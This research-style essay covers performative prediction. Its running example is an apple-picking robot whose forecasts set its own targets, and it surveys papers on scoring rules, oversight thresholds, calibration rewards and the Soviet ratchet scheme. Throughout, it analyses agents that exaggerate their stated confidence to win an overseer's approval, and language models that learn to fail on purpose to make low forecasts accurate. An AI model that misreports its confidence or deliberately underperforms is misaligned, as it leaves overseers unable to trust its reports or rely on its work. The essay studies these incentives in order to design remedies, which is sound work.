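*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with it.

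Suppose a newspaper predicts a candidate's share of the vote, and some readers respond by joining the winning side. On a square graph with the predicted share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, the actual share traces an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. The line must touch the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, so at least one prediction will come true even after the newspaper prints it. There may be several such predictions, and some may be bad for everyone.

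### From forecast to harvest

Suppose the robot can pick at most 10 apples, and otherwise delivers λ times its forecast v:

R(v) = min(λ · v, 10)

(Here λ is a plain multiple of the forecast, so it can be above 1.) A forecast is self-consistent if R(v) = v.

| λ | Self-consistent forecasts | Where repeated updating leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | To 0 from any start |
| 1 | Every value from 0 to 10 | Nowhere, since the first forecast is already right |
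| 1.2 | 0 and 10 | To 10 from any start above 0 |

With λ = 1.2, a forecast of 0 is self-consistent but unstable. If the forecaster predicts 0.1 by mistake, the robot picks 0.12, and the next forecast is further from 0. If the forecaster predicts 9.9 instead of 10, the robot still picks 10, so the error disappears. The first row is the end point of the daily decline that the 80% rule caused earlier.

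The orchard is the same in all three rows, and the robot could always pick 10. Yet a forecast of 0 is accurate in the first row, and so is a forecast of 6 in the second. Adding a constant to the rule removes the zero, but the constant then helps determine which forecast comes true. If the robot delivers 2 + 0.6v, the only self-consistent forecast is 5, and if it delivers 4 + 0.5v, the only one is 8. A designer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which target is right. That would require knowing what the robot would have picked with a different target, which a record of correct forecasts doesn't include.

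If the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the orchard's owner sends a helper whenever the forecast is below 5, and the harvest is 8 with the helper and 4 without. A forecast of 4 then leads to a harvest of 8, and a forecast of 8 leads to a harvest of 4. A forecaster that always predicts the last harvest alternates between 4 and 8 forever. The best single forecast is 5, which is one apple too high. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar case in which there is a best forecast but no self-consistent one.

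Randomizing can make the forecasts right on average. If the forecaster predicts 5 on three days out of four and slightly less than 5 on the other, the harvest averages 5, as predicted. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) describes a general result of this kind by Farina and Perdomo, which holds however abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast. But the robot's owner still gets a wrong forecast every day.

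### Why accuracy can favor easy targets

Now suppose the robot meets a target of 2 exactly, whatever the weather. It meets a target of 8 only on average, and its harvests vary with a standard deviation of 3. If the forecast is also the target, both 2 and 8 are self-consistent. But the expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = (forecast − average return)² + variance of the return

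The first part is zero for both forecasts. The variance is 0 for the target of 2 and 9 for the target of 8, so a forecaster that minimizes its squared error does better with the low target. This is because the robot is more predictable when it aims low. The forecaster's objective doesn't reward making the robot's work easier.

Whether the forecaster learns this depends on its training method. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the data as they are, from *steering*, which moves the data to where they are easier to fit. If the forecaster now predicts 8, a forecast of 2 has a high expected squared error on existing harvests, 36 + 9 = 45. If the forecaster switched to 2, the target and the harvests would shift to match, and the error would drop to 0. Fitting past data therefore keeps the forecast at 8. An outer loop that tries out whole forecasters and keeps those with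 the smallest errors would select the one that predicts 2.

Steering leads to predictable outcomes, which can be high or low. If the robot's small harvests were erratic and its large ones reliable, the same outer loop would favor a high forecast.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the standard terms for this difference in *Performative Prediction*. A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. It is *performatively optimal* if its expected loss on that data is no larger than any other model's would be on the data the other model would produce. In the example, the forecasts of 2 and 8 are both stable, but only 2 is optimal.

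A designer can check stability by collecting data, refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Optimality is harder to check because it depends on the data that undeployed models would produce.

In *repeated retraining*, the designer deploys a model, collects the data it produces, fits a new model and starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

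ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. For a forecast of one number with squared error, γ and β are equal. The condition then requires the outcome to move by less than one unit for each unit of forecast.

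The robot with λ = 0.8 satisfies this condition, so the theorem guarantees that retraining will converge. It converges to a forecast of 0, which is also performatively optimal because its error is zero. This forecast meets both standards even though the robot picks nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss function has strong enough curvature. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with a stronger response, in which retraining converges to a stable model with the worst performance of any model.

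A café can have the same structure. Suppose its hourly takings are 0.8 times its daily opening hours, because more people become regulars when it is open longer, and its daily costs are half the square of those hours. When it opens for 10 hours, it takes 8 an hour and makes a profit of 80 − 50 = 30. Each month, the owner chooses the hours that would maximize profit if hourly takings stayed the same as the month before. She first cuts to 8 hours, expecting a profit of 32, but the shorter hours reduce takings to 6.4 an hour and profit to 19.2. She then cuts to 6.4 hours, and so on until the café is closed.

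In a later paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can always find *calibrated* forecasts, even when outcomes respond abruptly. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can have the largest possible squared error, because they make the outcome as unpredictable as it can be. He treats this as a reason to look beyond calibration. For the robot, however, choosing the forecast with the smallest squared error would mean choosing the target of 2, so the designer needs some other standard to decide how many apples he wants.

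### When the whole policy changes the environment

*Performative reinforcement learning* applies these ideas to agents whose policy affects how their environment behaves. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods looked for stable policies, which can be worse than the optimal policy by a fixed amount.

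Their own method tries small variations of a policy and measures how the reward changes once the environment has responded. They prove that it finds an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that the agent visits every state often enough, and that a bonus for random behavior is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The method could get the robot out of the trap at 0 because it optimizes for reward rather than forecast accuracy. But if the reward is the number of apples, the robot becomes a maximizer (apart from the bonus), and its target no longer limits it.

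Mandal studies whether randomizing over policies guarantees stability, as it does for forecasts. The answer depends on which alternatives the designer considers:

- *Local stability* compares the agent's choices with others in the states that its current policies visit, and gives the most weight to the states they visit most. Mandal's algorithm always approaches local stability, and the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.
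- *Global stability* compares the policies with every alternative, including one that would spend its time in other states. Mandal gives an example in which a policy is exactly locally stable, but no mixture of policies comes close to global stability.

The robot that stays in the south field could pass the local test by choosing well among the trees it visits, even though it would pick far more if it went north.

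If the environment's transitions change only within a limited range, Mandal's second algorithm gets within a certain distance of global stability. He also proves that some distance is unavoidable when the agent learns only from its own episodes. With γ = 0.9, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. Even the global test measures an alternative policy only in the environment that the old policies created. If past harvests have set the target at 8, the test shows whether another policy would do better against a target of 8, but not whether a different target would have been better.

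### What scoring rules can repair

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast affects nothing but the score. The Brier score, a common example, is minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the robot forecasts the chance that it will fill a crate. A higher forecast raises its target, so it works a little harder. If the forecast is f, the actual chance is 0.6 + 0.2f.

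| Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 75%, but the robot gets a better score by predicting 83.3%. Exaggerating moves the actual chance further from 50%, which makes the result easier to predict, and this improves the score more than the forecast's error lowers it. These numbers are an instance of the biased-coin example that Perdomo and colleagues use to distinguish the stable forecast from the optimal one. If the self-consistent forecast were 25%, the robot would score best by predicting 16.7%.

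Audits can reduce the exaggeration but usually can't eliminate it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected penalty rises with the distance between the report and the honest forecast. In the crate example, an expected penalty equal to the squared distance brings the best forecast down to 78.1%, and a penalty ten times larger brings it down to 75.5%. Chan proves that, under any strictly proper rule, no finite penalty brings the best forecast all the way to the honest one unless the honest forecast is 50% or a certainty. Halving a small exaggeration halves the gain but quarters the expected penalty, so a small enough exaggeration gains the forecaster more than the audit takes away.

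Chan's second model covers forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely. In it, a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, but if a newspaper publishes that figure, many of her supporters stay at home and her chance drops to about 64%. Chan counts 90% as the honest forecast because it was her chance before publication, but it is inaccurate once published. The self-consistent forecast is about 78%, which would match her chance of winning after it was published. An audit that enforced Chan's standard here would require an inaccurate forecast.

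His remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed sum whatever happens and rely on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing from changing the outcome. Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms, since it is unclear how to impose the cost of an audit on them. He also notes that the audit presupposes some knowledge of the true probability. If the robot's designer already had an independent estimate of what the robot could pick, the designer could base the target on that estimate.

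Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) were interested in proposals for "oracle" AI systems that would only make predictions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, they count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. When the function that describes how the outcome's probabilities depend on the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

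They also limit how large the error can be. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the crate example, this limit is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 percentage points, which is exactly the robot's error.

When there are two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the forecast's error as small as he likes by choosing the right scoring rule, but the stakes become very uneven. If the outcome's probability can move as much as the forecast does and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.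 A learner trained on such a rule might predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. A harvest of 0 to 60 apples has 61 possible outcomes, so this result applies to a full forecast of the robot's return.

To see how large the errors might be in practice, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes and calculated the best forecast under the Brier score. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. These are toy problems, so they are weak evidence about any particular agent, but they show that large errors don't require a carefully chosen example.

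Even if a rule guaranteed self-consistent forecasts, the forecaster could still prefer some of them to others. In another of their examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The Brier score rates the 10% and 90% predictions equally and the 60% prediction lower, so a forecaster might predict 90%, and thereby make a run likely, simply because that outcome is easy to predict.

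Repeated retraining avoids this preference because it holds the outcome fixed while it improves the forecast. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The forecaster is honest and isn't trying to bring about either result, but what happens to the bank depends on the forecaster's first guess.

### Forecasting the return for each target

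The forecaster could instead answer a question whose answer doesn't depend on its forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. A forecast of many cases can lead to social distancing, which may make the forecast wrong. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it can be correct whichever policy the government then chooses.

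For the robot, this means forecasting the return for each possible target instead of the return that will occur. It might predict 2 apples for a target of 2, an average of 8 for a target of 8, and still only 8 for a target of 12. The designer can then set the target at 80% of the largest predicted return, or 6.4. When the robot delivers 6.4 apples, the forecaster updates its prediction for a target of 6.4 but doesn't change its prediction for 12. The next day's target is therefore 6.4 again, and the harvest doesn't shrink.

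The answer does not depend on the forecast if the target accounts for the forecast's entire effect on the return. Boeken and colleagues state this as a condition called *d-separation* on a causal diagram. In the simplest case, every chain of arrows from the forecast to the return must pass through the target, and nothing else may influence both the target and the return. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient if the designer knows only the diagram. If the condition fails, some system with the same arrows has no correct forecast.

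Even when a question is well posed, a forecaster can sometimes reduce its error by giving a false answer. Suppose the designer chooses whichever target has the higher predicted return. The forecaster can falsely predict that a target of 8 would yield only 1 apple. The designer then chooses the target of 2, the robot meets it exactly, and the forecaster's squared error is 0 instead of 9. The false prediction goes undetected because the robot never tries the target of 8.

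Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation in general. They assume only that a slightly wrong forecast of some easy case scores better than a correct forecast of some hard case, as it does under the usual rules. They construct a decision procedure that chooses the hard case unless the forecaster misreports. The result holds even if every option has some chance of being chosen.

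Their first solution is to reward the forecaster according to how good the decision turns out to be. Suppose the designer values each apple at 0.1 points, so that a target of 8 is worth 0.8 on average and a target of 2 is worth 0.2. If the forecaster receives the same points, it loses 0.6 by lying about the target of 8. The designer can then add an accuracy bonus of up to, say, 0.5 points without making the lie worthwhile. This solution requires a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast, and a known minimum gap between the values of the options. It also makes the forecaster's reward depend on the result, so the score must measure what the designer values and not how easily the agent passes.

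The second solution is to stop penalizing the forecaster for noise. The designer uses the same target several times, estimates how much the results vary by themselves, and subtracts this from the forecaster's error. If the robot fills a share s of n crates under one target, the corrected error is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

With a forecast of 75% and 7 full crates out of 10, the corrected score is 0.0025 − 0.0233, or about −0.021. A single score can be negative, but the average over many batches equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. The same correction would remove the 9 points of squared error that come from the weather at a target of 8. An honest forecaster would then score equally well with a target of 2 or 8 and have no reason to steer the designer towards 2.

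This correction makes honesty optimal, but the designer has to try every target now and then, because the correction can't detect a false forecast about a target that is never used. An older method, which Boeken and colleagues compare with theirs, divides each score by the probability of choosing that target. The score for a target chosen one day in ten then counts ten times as much, so the forecaster gains nothing by making that target rarer. The designer has to know these probabilities or estimate them without bias.

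Boeken and colleagues show that training on enough data gives a correct forecast in one round if every target has some chance of being used and the answers don't depend on the forecast. Retraining then leaves the forecast unchanged. Their proofs cover forecasts of probabilities, and they only conjecture that the theory extends to forecasts of a single number, such as an average harvest. They also assume a finite list of options, so a designer would have to divide a continuous range of targets into steps.

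### When the target doesn't block the forecast's influence

The condition fails if the forecast can affect the return other than through the target. In a plain Q-learner, the Q-values behind the forecast also guide the policy, so changing them can change the harvest even if the target stays at 8. The return for a target of 8 then has no single value. The owner who sends a helper when the forecast is low creates the same problem. The forecaster can handle the helper by predicting the harvest for each target with and without him, but it's harder to list every way a policy might use its own Q-values.

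The weather can also make the condition fail. Suppose the designer sets a low target if either the forecast is low or it is raining, and rain reduces the harvest. On a day with a low target, a high forecast then means it must be raining, so the forecast and the harvest are linked again, even though the forecast has no effect on the weather. Making separate forecasts for wet and dry days solves this, provided the forecaster knows about everything else that influences both the target and the harvest.

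Finally, the forecast may change what the robot can do. If low forecasts keep its targets low all summer, it gets no practice at reaching the high branches. By autumn its return with a target of 8 will be lower than it would have been after a summer of high forecasts. Even if each day's forecast affects that day's harvest only through the target, earlier forecasts have also affected it through the robot's skills.

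## Can the forecast be kept honest when the agent has a stake in the target?

When the apple-picking robot earns a point for each apple above its target, every apple it takes off its forecast is worth 0.8 points. The designer might try to stop this by subtracting a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the robot expects to pick m apples whatever it forecasts, the part of its payoff that depends on its forecast v has the form

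−c · (v − m)² + s · v

Here c is the weight of the penalty and s is the *stake*, the amount the agent gains for each unit it adds to its forecast. The robot's stake is −0.8, because low forecasts pay. The payoff is highest where its slope, −2c(v − m) + s, is zero, so the best forecast is

v = m + s / (2c)

With c = 1, the agent overstates its forecast by 0.1 when s = 0.2 and understates it by 0.1 when s = −0.2. The robot understates its forecast by 0.4, which is why a harvest of 4 led to a forecast of 3.6 in the earlier gradient example.

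Making the penalty ten times heavier reduces the agent's optimal exaggeration from 0.1 to 0.01, but no finite penalty removes it. The reason is the same one that kept Chan's audits from removing it.

### Confidence that decides whether an agent may act alone

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study this problem in agents that have to state their confidence before they act. For example, a coding agent might report a 92% chance that its change to a program is correct, and an overseer lets it go ahead if the figure is high enough. The agent's payoff is

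−c · (r − p)² + w · q(r) · R

where p is its true chance of success, r is the chance it reports, q(r) is the probability of approval after that report, R is the reward from the task, and w is the weight on acting alone. High reports pay here, but the same formula describes understatement if approval becomes less likely as the report rises.

If the probability of approval rises smoothly with the report, the stake is w · R times the slope of q. For small stakes, the agent therefore exaggerates by about w · R · q′(p) / (2c). With c = 1, w · R = 0.2 and a slope of 1, the exaggeration is about 10 percentage points. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the factor ½ with p(1 − p). This halves the exaggeration when p = ½ and shrinks it further when p is close to 0 or 1, but doesn't eliminate it.

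With a fixed threshold, the agent either reports its true chance or claims exactly the threshold. It exaggerates if w · R exceeds c times the squared gap between the threshold and its true chance. If the threshold is 70%, c is 1 and acting is in itself worth 0.04 (w · R), agents with a true chance between 50% and 70% all claim 70%. An agent with a 40% chance reports it honestly, because the penalty for claiming 70% would be 0.09.

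The trilemma in the title concerns three goals: always choosing the most rewarding action, always reporting the true chance of success, and always getting approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve all three if, on some tasks, the most rewarding action's true chance of success is below the approval threshold. An honest report on such a task is too low to win approval. An agent can achieve any two of the goals by asking for permission, exaggerating, or switching to a safer action, if there is one, that it can honestly rate above the threshold.

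This impossibility theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and an overseer who sets a threshold presumably wants to refuse some actions. The theorem also depends on a strict definition of honesty. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 55% chance on the rest, and reports 75% every time. Its reports are calibrated, because it succeeds 75% of the time, and it always clears a threshold of 70%. But the overseer learns nothing about which tasks are risky. The formula for exaggeration is more informative than the theorem because it predicts how large the distortion will be.

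An overseer who knows the stake can make the right decisions without honest reports. Suppose he wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and acting alone is again worth 0.04 to the agent. He raises the threshold to 90%, which is 70% plus the square root of 0.04. An agent with a 75% chance claims 90%, because the lie lowers its expected score by 0.0225 and approval gains it 0.04. An agent with a 65% chance would lose 0.0625 by claiming 90%, which is more than it would gain, so it reports 65% and the overseer refuses it.

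Lovén and colleagues prove that such a threshold is optimal if the reward is the same for every task and the agent doesn't switch to another action. The method fails if acting alone is worth more than 0.09, because the threshold would have to be above 100%. It also wouldn't help a designer who needs to know the actual percentage. A robot that can fill 75% of its crates and one that can fill 85% would both report 90%, so the designer would set the same target for both.

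Exaggeration is slow to detect from results. By the paper's formula, testing for an exaggeration of 10 percentage points takes about 600 observations, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 5% each. Testing for 5 points takes about 2,400. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so doubling the accuracy penalty halves the exaggeration but quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. An agent that claims certainty is easier to catch, because one failure proves it wrong.

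### What the experiment tested

Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They had the language model Qwen-2.5-7B produce up to 32 answers to each task, and calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it had given to the words. A program then kept the answer with the highest payoff, which combined a penalty for inaccurate confidence with a bonus for clearing the threshold. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

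With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average squared error by 41% compared with no bonus. Selection without a bonus had halved the error, so choosing among answers was not harmful in itself. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 70%, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program made no selection. All five of the paper's hypotheses also held for Gemma 2 and Yi, two other models with about 9 billion parameters. (They revised the tests for two of the hypotheses after fixing the original versions, and published both.)

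None of these models learned to exaggerate. The program rewarded answers above the threshold that arose from the model's ordinary variation, much as an outer loop can favor robots that happen to have low forecasts. The experiment shows that selection can produce the predicted distortion, but it doesn't show that training a model on the same payoff would. In theory, a learner that makes only small changes may stay honest under a sharp threshold, because raising a report slightly makes the report less accurate without getting it approved.

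### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up some of the agent's autonomy. In one, *commitment*, the designer decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone. The agent reports truthfully and hands a task to a person or a more capable system if the designer hasn't approved it or if the agent's true chance of success is below the threshold.

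Nothing in the agent's payoff makes it follow this rule. Lovén and colleagues assume that some enforcement mechanism blocks any departure from it, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't supply one. This is a large assumption, because a verifier would need to know the agent's true chance of success to check each report, and results reveal a false report only slowly. The method also needs someone who can do the difficult tasks well. If human reviewers approve whatever the agent is unsure about, the quality of the work falls.

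Under *role separation*, one part of the system, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, reports the chance of success. The designer trains the critic only on accuracy, so it has no stake in the target and does best by reporting the true chance. No one has to enforce honesty, but the critic needs as much information about the actor's chances as the actor has. The system also skips any task the critic rates below the threshold.

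A small error in the critic matters more for safety than for its accuracy score. If its errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its average squared error rises by only 0.0025. But if the errors are normally distributed and the tasks' true chances are spread evenly around the threshold, about 2% of all tasks will get approval when they shouldn't.

### Failing on purpose to match a forecast

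An agent that can influence the result can also score well on accuracy by forecasting failure and then failing. For example, a robot can predict that a crate will be empty and make the forecast perfectly accurate by leaving it empty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had to rule this out when they trained language models to state their confidence. Standard training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs it nothing. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

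correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. A model that answers correctly with probability p and honestly reports q = p expects p from the first term and loses p(1 − p) through the second, which leaves p². The table compares this with two other rewards for an honest model.

| Chance of success | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
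|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the Brier score alone, certain failure scores as well as certain success, and both score better than anything in between. Adding the correctness reward means that any increase in the chance of success raises the expected reward. The log score is also proper, but if it replaces the Brier score in this combination, a model with an even chance of success expects −0.19 from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberate failure. Failing on purpose is then better whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

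Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule makes honest confidence optimal for a given answer. A low forecast is penalized more if the answer succeeds than if it fails. If the reward for correctness is at least as large as this extra penalty at every forecast, the model also prefers the answer most likely to be correct. Under the Brier score, a model that reports p loses (1 − p)² if it succeeds and p² if it fails. The difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. Under the log score, a model that reports 1% loses 4.6 if it succeeds and 0.01 if it fails. The difference grows without limit as the report approaches zero, so no finite reward is large enough for every forecast.

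In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration reward made the model's stated confidence much more accurate without making the answers much worse. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, calibration reward |
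|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other kinds of test, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The reward encourages the model to report the information it has about its own accuracy, but it can't supply that information for tasks unlike those in training. The improvement also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the error for Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

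A model trained only to forecast whether its answers are correct can learn to fail deliberately. Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the same training only to the part of the response that discussed and stated its confidence, accuracy was 62%.

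One experiment tested the log score on a task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicts the next one. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score did this almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, perhaps because it had no obvious way to fail on purpose. An incentive to fail therefore doesn't guarantee that training will teach a model to fail.

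The p² formula can also discourage effort on difficult tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 20% earns only 0.04, compared with 0.2 under the correctness reward alone. If the attempt uses effort worth 0.05, the model does better by giving up.

A stake in low forecasts makes this worse. Suppose the model also gains 0.2 · (1 − q), because a lower forecast q gives it an easier target. It will understate its chance of success by 10 percentage points. If its true chance is 10% or less, it reports zero and its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it tries or not, so even the smallest penalty for effort would make it fail on purpose.

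### A bonus for naming a high target

Soviet planners tried to discourage low forecasts by paying for high ones. Under a reform that began in 1971, an enterprise could choose its own target, and its bonus depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman analyzed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

The planners first give the enterprise a provisional target and a provisional bonus. The enterprise may then name a different target, which changes its bonus by a fixed amount for each unit of difference. After production, it earns a set amount for each unit above the target it named, or pays a set amount for each unit below. The rate for changing the target must lie between the rates for a surplus and a shortfall. The Soviet rules required the surplus rate to be at least 30% lower than the rate for changing the target, and the shortfall rate at least 30% higher.

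Suppose the rates are 0.3 for a surplus, 0.5 for the chosen target and 0.8 for a shortfall, and both provisional figures are zero. An enterprise that knows it will make 8 units does best by choosing 8 as its target.

| Named target | For the target | For the surplus or shortfall | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 3.4 |

If the enterprise is uncertain about its output, raising its target by one unit gains it 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when output turns out higher than the target and loses it 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 when output turns out lower. The expected gain and loss balance when the enterprise has a 60% chance of reaching the target. It therefore names its 40% quantile, the level that output has a 40% chance of falling below. If all outputs between 5 and 10 are equally likely, it names 7. A planner who wants the median can space the three rates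 equally, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The named target isn't always a plain forecast. Weitzman shows that an enterprise that dislikes risk will name a lower target. Being able to make extra effort can raise the target instead. Suppose the penalty for a shortfall is 0.8 per unit, but the enterprise can make up the shortfall with extra effort at a cost of 0.6 per unit. Being short then costs it only 0.6, so it names a target that its output without extra effort would reach only a third of the time.

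If both provisional figures are zero, the bonus is 0.5 for each unit produced, minus 0.2 for each unit by which output exceeds the forecast or 0.3 for each unit by which it falls short. The scheme works because the enterprise is paid for output and fined for forecasting errors, so it has no separate reason to want a low target. It also has no reason to discard output to match its forecast, because each unit above the forecast still earns 0.3. Like the correctness reward in the language-model experiments, the payment for output is larger than the fine for exceeding the forecast.

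### Outweighing a stake or canceling it

An accuracy penalty can outweigh a fixed prize if winning the prize requires a large enough misstatement. If approval is worth 10 points and c is 1, no robot will misstate its expected harvest by more than the square root of 10, or about 3.2 apples, to get approved. If c is 10, the limit is 1 apple.

A stake is harder to outweigh when the agent gains from every unit by which it shifts the forecast. The fines in the Soviet scheme work better here than a squared penalty, because they rise at a constant rate from the first unit of error. Suppose the enterprise gains an extra 0.1 for each unit it takes off its target, perhaps because a lower target gives its managers a quieter year. If it knows it will make 8, it still names 8, since understating costs it 0.2 per unit. But if any output between 5 and 10 is equally likely, it names 6 instead of the 7 it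 would name without the extra gain. If the extra gain is above 0.2 per unit, it names the lowest target allowed.

A heavier penalty for forecast error can also bring back deliberate failure. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for filling a crate and loses 0.8q because its forecast q sets its target. With a squared penalty of weight 1, it understates its chance of success by 40 percentage points, reporting 50% when the true chance is 90%, for example. With weight 10, it understates by only 4 points if it honestly tries to fill the crate. But it can earn 0 by forecasting failure and leaving the crate empty, which is now better than trying unless its chance of success is above about 98%.

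A larger reward for a full crate would solve this only if the stake in the forecast didn't grow with it. If the designer multiplies both by 10, the robot goes back to understating its chance by 40 points. It is better to cancel the stake by adding 0.8q to the robot's payoff, as the Soviet scheme did by paying for higher targets. With a penalty of weight 1, the payoff is then the calibration reward, and the robot does best by reporting honestly and trying to fill the crate. But the designer has to know how large the stake is. If he adds 1.0q by mistake, the robot exaggerates its chance by 10 points.

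### When this year's result sets the next starting target

Weitzman treated the provisional target as fixed. This matters because each extra unit of provisional target lowers the enterprise's bonus by 0.5. If next year's provisional target is 80% of this year's output, and the provisional bonus doesn't change, the ratchet effect returns.

The enterprise that can make 8 units could forecast 6 and make 6. It would earn 3.0 instead of 4.0 this year, but its next provisional target would be 4.8 instead of 6.4, which saves it 0.8 a year. If the planners keep that lower target for two years or more, the enterprise gains by holding back. Its forecast is accurate, so it pays no fine.

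The planners intended to fix all the figures at the start of each five-year plan, and Weitzman thought this delay would make the problem much less acute but not remove it. How much it helps depends on which years' output determines the next plan's provisional target. If only the last year's output does, the enterprise loses 1.0 by holding back 2 units that year and gains 0.8 in each of the next five years, or 4.0 in total. If the average of all five years does, the enterprise has to hold back every year, and it loses 5.0 to gain the same 4.0.

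*The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on the original paper, began to analyze this interaction over two periods. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect, but slides are weak evidence of what Soviet enterprises did. Weitzman had seen reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, which is a simpler reason it could have failed.

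However heavily it is weighted, an accuracy score can't outweigh this kind of stake, because the agent makes its low forecast come true. Doubling all three Soviet rates wouldn't help either, since it would also double the savings from a lower provisional target. A separate payment for output could help. If producing one more unit this year raises the provisional target by 0.8 for five years, that unit earns the enterprise 0.5 now and costs it 2.0 later. The enterprise would gain by producing all it could only if the planners added more than 1.5 for every unit produced.

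## Which separations remove the incentive without freezing the target?

To cancel the agent's stake with an extra reward, a designer has to know how large the stake is. The designer could instead separate the parts of the system so that the agent gains nothing from a false forecast. But if the parts are separated too thoroughly, the target stops responding to what the agent can achieve.

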